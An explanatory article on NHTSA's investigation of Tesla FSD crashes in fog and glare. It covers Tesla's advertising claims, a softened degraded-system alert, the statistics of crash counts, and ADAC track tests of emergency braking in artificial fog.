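Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those about "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash and the reduction of false alarms.

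### Tesla's case, and its advertising

Tesla generally argues that the driver is responsible. It has told regulators and courts that it repeatedly warns drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self driving tech*, which covers another FSD investigation. Tesla did not immediately comment on the March upgrade, Newsday reported.

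This defence is partly right, because a driver who is watching the road can see fog without an alert and can take over much faster than someone who has been reading. But the driver can't see what the model has detected. A person may recognise the car ahead through moderate fog and reasonably assume that FSD has recognised it too. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

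Tesla's publicity makes that misunderstanding more likely. In its letter, NHTSA quotes 15 examples and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, its chief executive, Elon Musk, replied "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes these posts has no reason to expect a limit, even though the posts don't define the system's ODD. The case for relying on the driver's judgement would be stronger if Tesla described the same limits in its advertising as in its warnings.

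*NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), a Chinese article labelled as AI-generated, reports better speed control for bad weather in FSD version 15, released in November 2026. It cites no release note or test, and the change remains unconfirmed. If the change is real, its value will depend on whether the car slows early enough and by enough for its reduced detection range.

### A quieter warning

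In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and what Tesla measured about drivers' ability to notice the alert afterwards. It also asks about every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false alarms about visibility and the needless braking or slowing that came with them, and whether those changes also increased missed detections.

A manufacturer might understandably want fewer alarms. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded in one minute of driving out of 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of those minutes but also flags 2% of the good ones. Over 1,000 minutes, it gives about 20 false alerts and, on average, slightly less than one correct one. The driver hears a false alert roughly every 50 minutes, and because about 95% of all alerts are false, most people would soon stop paying attention to them.

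The manufacturer can raise the detector's threshold and accept more misses, or keep the threshold and make each alert, including false alarms, less annoying. The second option doesn't change the detector's performance, but drivers may then overlook correct alerts. A silent yellow message is particularly easy to miss for a driver looking into glare. NHTSA has asked for the studies that could show whether Tesla's change made drivers overlook correct alerts.

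A company running driverless taxis can keep its cars parked when fog is forecast, but it then loses fares and strands customers. A taxi already carrying a passenger has no driver to alert, so it must handle the fog at least until it has found a safe place to stop. Because a forecast covers a whole district, a cautious company would also cancel many trips that would have been safe. A Tesla owner can still make those trips by driving without the assistance.

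### Nine crashes and an unknown number of miles

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about one for every 356,000 vehicles, but that figure is a poor measure of risk because many of those cars may rarely use FSD, especially in fog. A useful rate would divide the crashes by the miles driven with FSD in reduced visibility. For example, if cars had driven a billion miles with FSD and one mile in 100 had reduced visibility, nine crashes would mean 0.9 per million such miles. If it were one mile in 1,000, the rate would be 9 per million.

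NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage from July 2024 onward, broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, including manual driving. It didn't ask for mileage by weather, so even complete answers wouldn't give a crash rate in fog or show whether people driving the same cars manually do better in fog. The data also wouldn't cover the period of the fatal crash, which happened before July 2024.

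The count of nine is also subject to chance. If crashes like these occur independently, it is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 4 to 17 over the same amount of driving. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), part of a separate audit, says that Tesla filed numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla reported the fatal crash in this investigation seven months after it happened.

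The public knows less than the regulator does. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much anyone can learn from such heavily redacted federal crash records. Without the description of a crash, an outside researcher can't tell whether glare, an unfamiliar object or something else caused it.

Crash investigations are much better at showing how a system fails than how often. A handful of well-documented cases can establish that an alert can come too late, or that a car can lose track of the vehicle ahead in dust without detecting that its cameras are impaired, however many miles are driven safely. But the list includes only crashes, so it leaves out every time the alert came early and the driver took over. The counts of correct alarms and misses that NHTSA requested could fill part of this gap.

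The agency counts a crash as relevant if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. This rightly includes crashes in which the system handed control to the driver five seconds before impact, since the driver may have had too little time to react.

### Six cars in artificial fog

A track test solves some of these problems because engineers can expose different cars to the same fog. ADAC, the German motoring club, tested automatic emergency braking in six cars in a weather hall at Roding in Bavaria. This function brakes when a collision is imminent while a person is driving. It is separate from FSD, the system NHTSA is investigating, so the Tesla result is not direct evidence about FSD.

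*ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, by 4activeSystems, describes tests in which cars drove at a constant 30 km/h towards a stationary dummy car or an adult pedestrian dummy crossing the road. The company supplied the dummies and has an interest in showing that such tests are worth doing. The hall produced heavy rain and fog at several strengths, and in one scenario a spotlight imitated low sun shining through the fog. ADAC repeated each run several times.

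No car completed every scenario without a mistake. Avto-magazin.si's *Megla in dež razkrivata nevarno slabost sodobnih avtomobilov* (2026), a report in a Slovenian car magazine, describes the results for four of the six:

| Car | Behaviour in the hardest conditions | Warning to the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz CLA | detected obstacles in dense fog and braked without a collision | not stated |
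| Nio EL6 | reacted inadequately or not at all when visibility was below 20 metres | not stated |
| Tesla | detected obstacles or gave a warning, but did not brake | sometimes |
| BYD | almost stopped reacting in heavy rain and dense fog | none that the system was impaired |

The Mercedes also had a lapse when it detected a crossing pedestrian, began to brake, then suddenly seemed to abandon the manoeuvre for no obvious reason. The Tesla had no trouble with rain or light fog. Its warnings in harder conditions may have been about the obstacle rather than the state of the cameras. A collision warning requires the system to have detected something, so it cannot replace a warning of impaired sensors, which is most useful when the system has detected nothing.

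With the delay and braking assumed earlier, a car at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop. So even with visibility somewhat below 20 metres, there was usually room to stop for the stationary car, and the failures came mainly from not detecting it or not acting on the detection. The successes may not carry over to higher speeds, because a car that first detects an obstacle at 20 metres can stop in time only from about 46 km/h or less.

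The BYD result is the clearest example of a system that neither handled the conditions nor flagged them. A warning would hardly have inconvenienced the driver, because emergency braking is a backup and the driver can continue without it. It would also have reduced availability very little, since the function had already stopped working.

### What the comparison says about radar

The Nio had radar as well as a camera and still did badly in dense fog, while the camera-only Tesla did better than many people would have expected. Avto-magazin.si concludes that more sensors don't necessarily produce better results. That is correct, but the cars also differ in their models, their braking rules and probably the quality of their sensors, so the comparison can't show whether adding radar to the Tesla would have made it brake.

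A fairer test would compare the same car with and without radar in the same fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for similar evidence, namely its validation results in reduced visibility before and after it moved to cameras alone, and comparisons between versions or configurations. Musk argues against radar, according to 试驾备忘录's summary, on the grounds that conflicting sensor readings confuse the system and create more risk than they remove. The same test could examine this by counting needless braking as well as missed obstacles.

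### How many runs would be enough?

Repeating a run guards against flukes, but a few repetitions can't show that the failure rate is low. If a car brakes correctly in all five runs of a scenario, its true failure rate there could still be as high as 45%, at a 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, the car would have to pass 299 runs in a row. A single collision, however, proves that the car can fail in those conditions.

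Failures can also come from conditions that nobody thought to include. In a separate test at night, ADAC (2026) found that emergency braking failed with some reflective work clothes and children's clothes. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) reports that all six cars had stopped in time for an adult in an ordinary high-visibility vest. Reflective clothing makes a person easier for human drivers to see, but it can cause emergency braking to fail. A monitor for fog or glare would probably not have flagged the problem, and neither would a detector that looks only for new classes.

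The 2026 protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, adds controlled changes to the standard test scenarios. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that the aim is for cars to perform as consistently on public roads as on the track. The changes should make it harder to tune a car to one dummy in one outfit, but the number of runs grows quickly. For example, three kinds of weather at three strengths, with a pedestrian dummy in four outfits and one version of the dummy car, make 45 combinations. At five runs each, that is 225 runs for each car tested, at a single speed.
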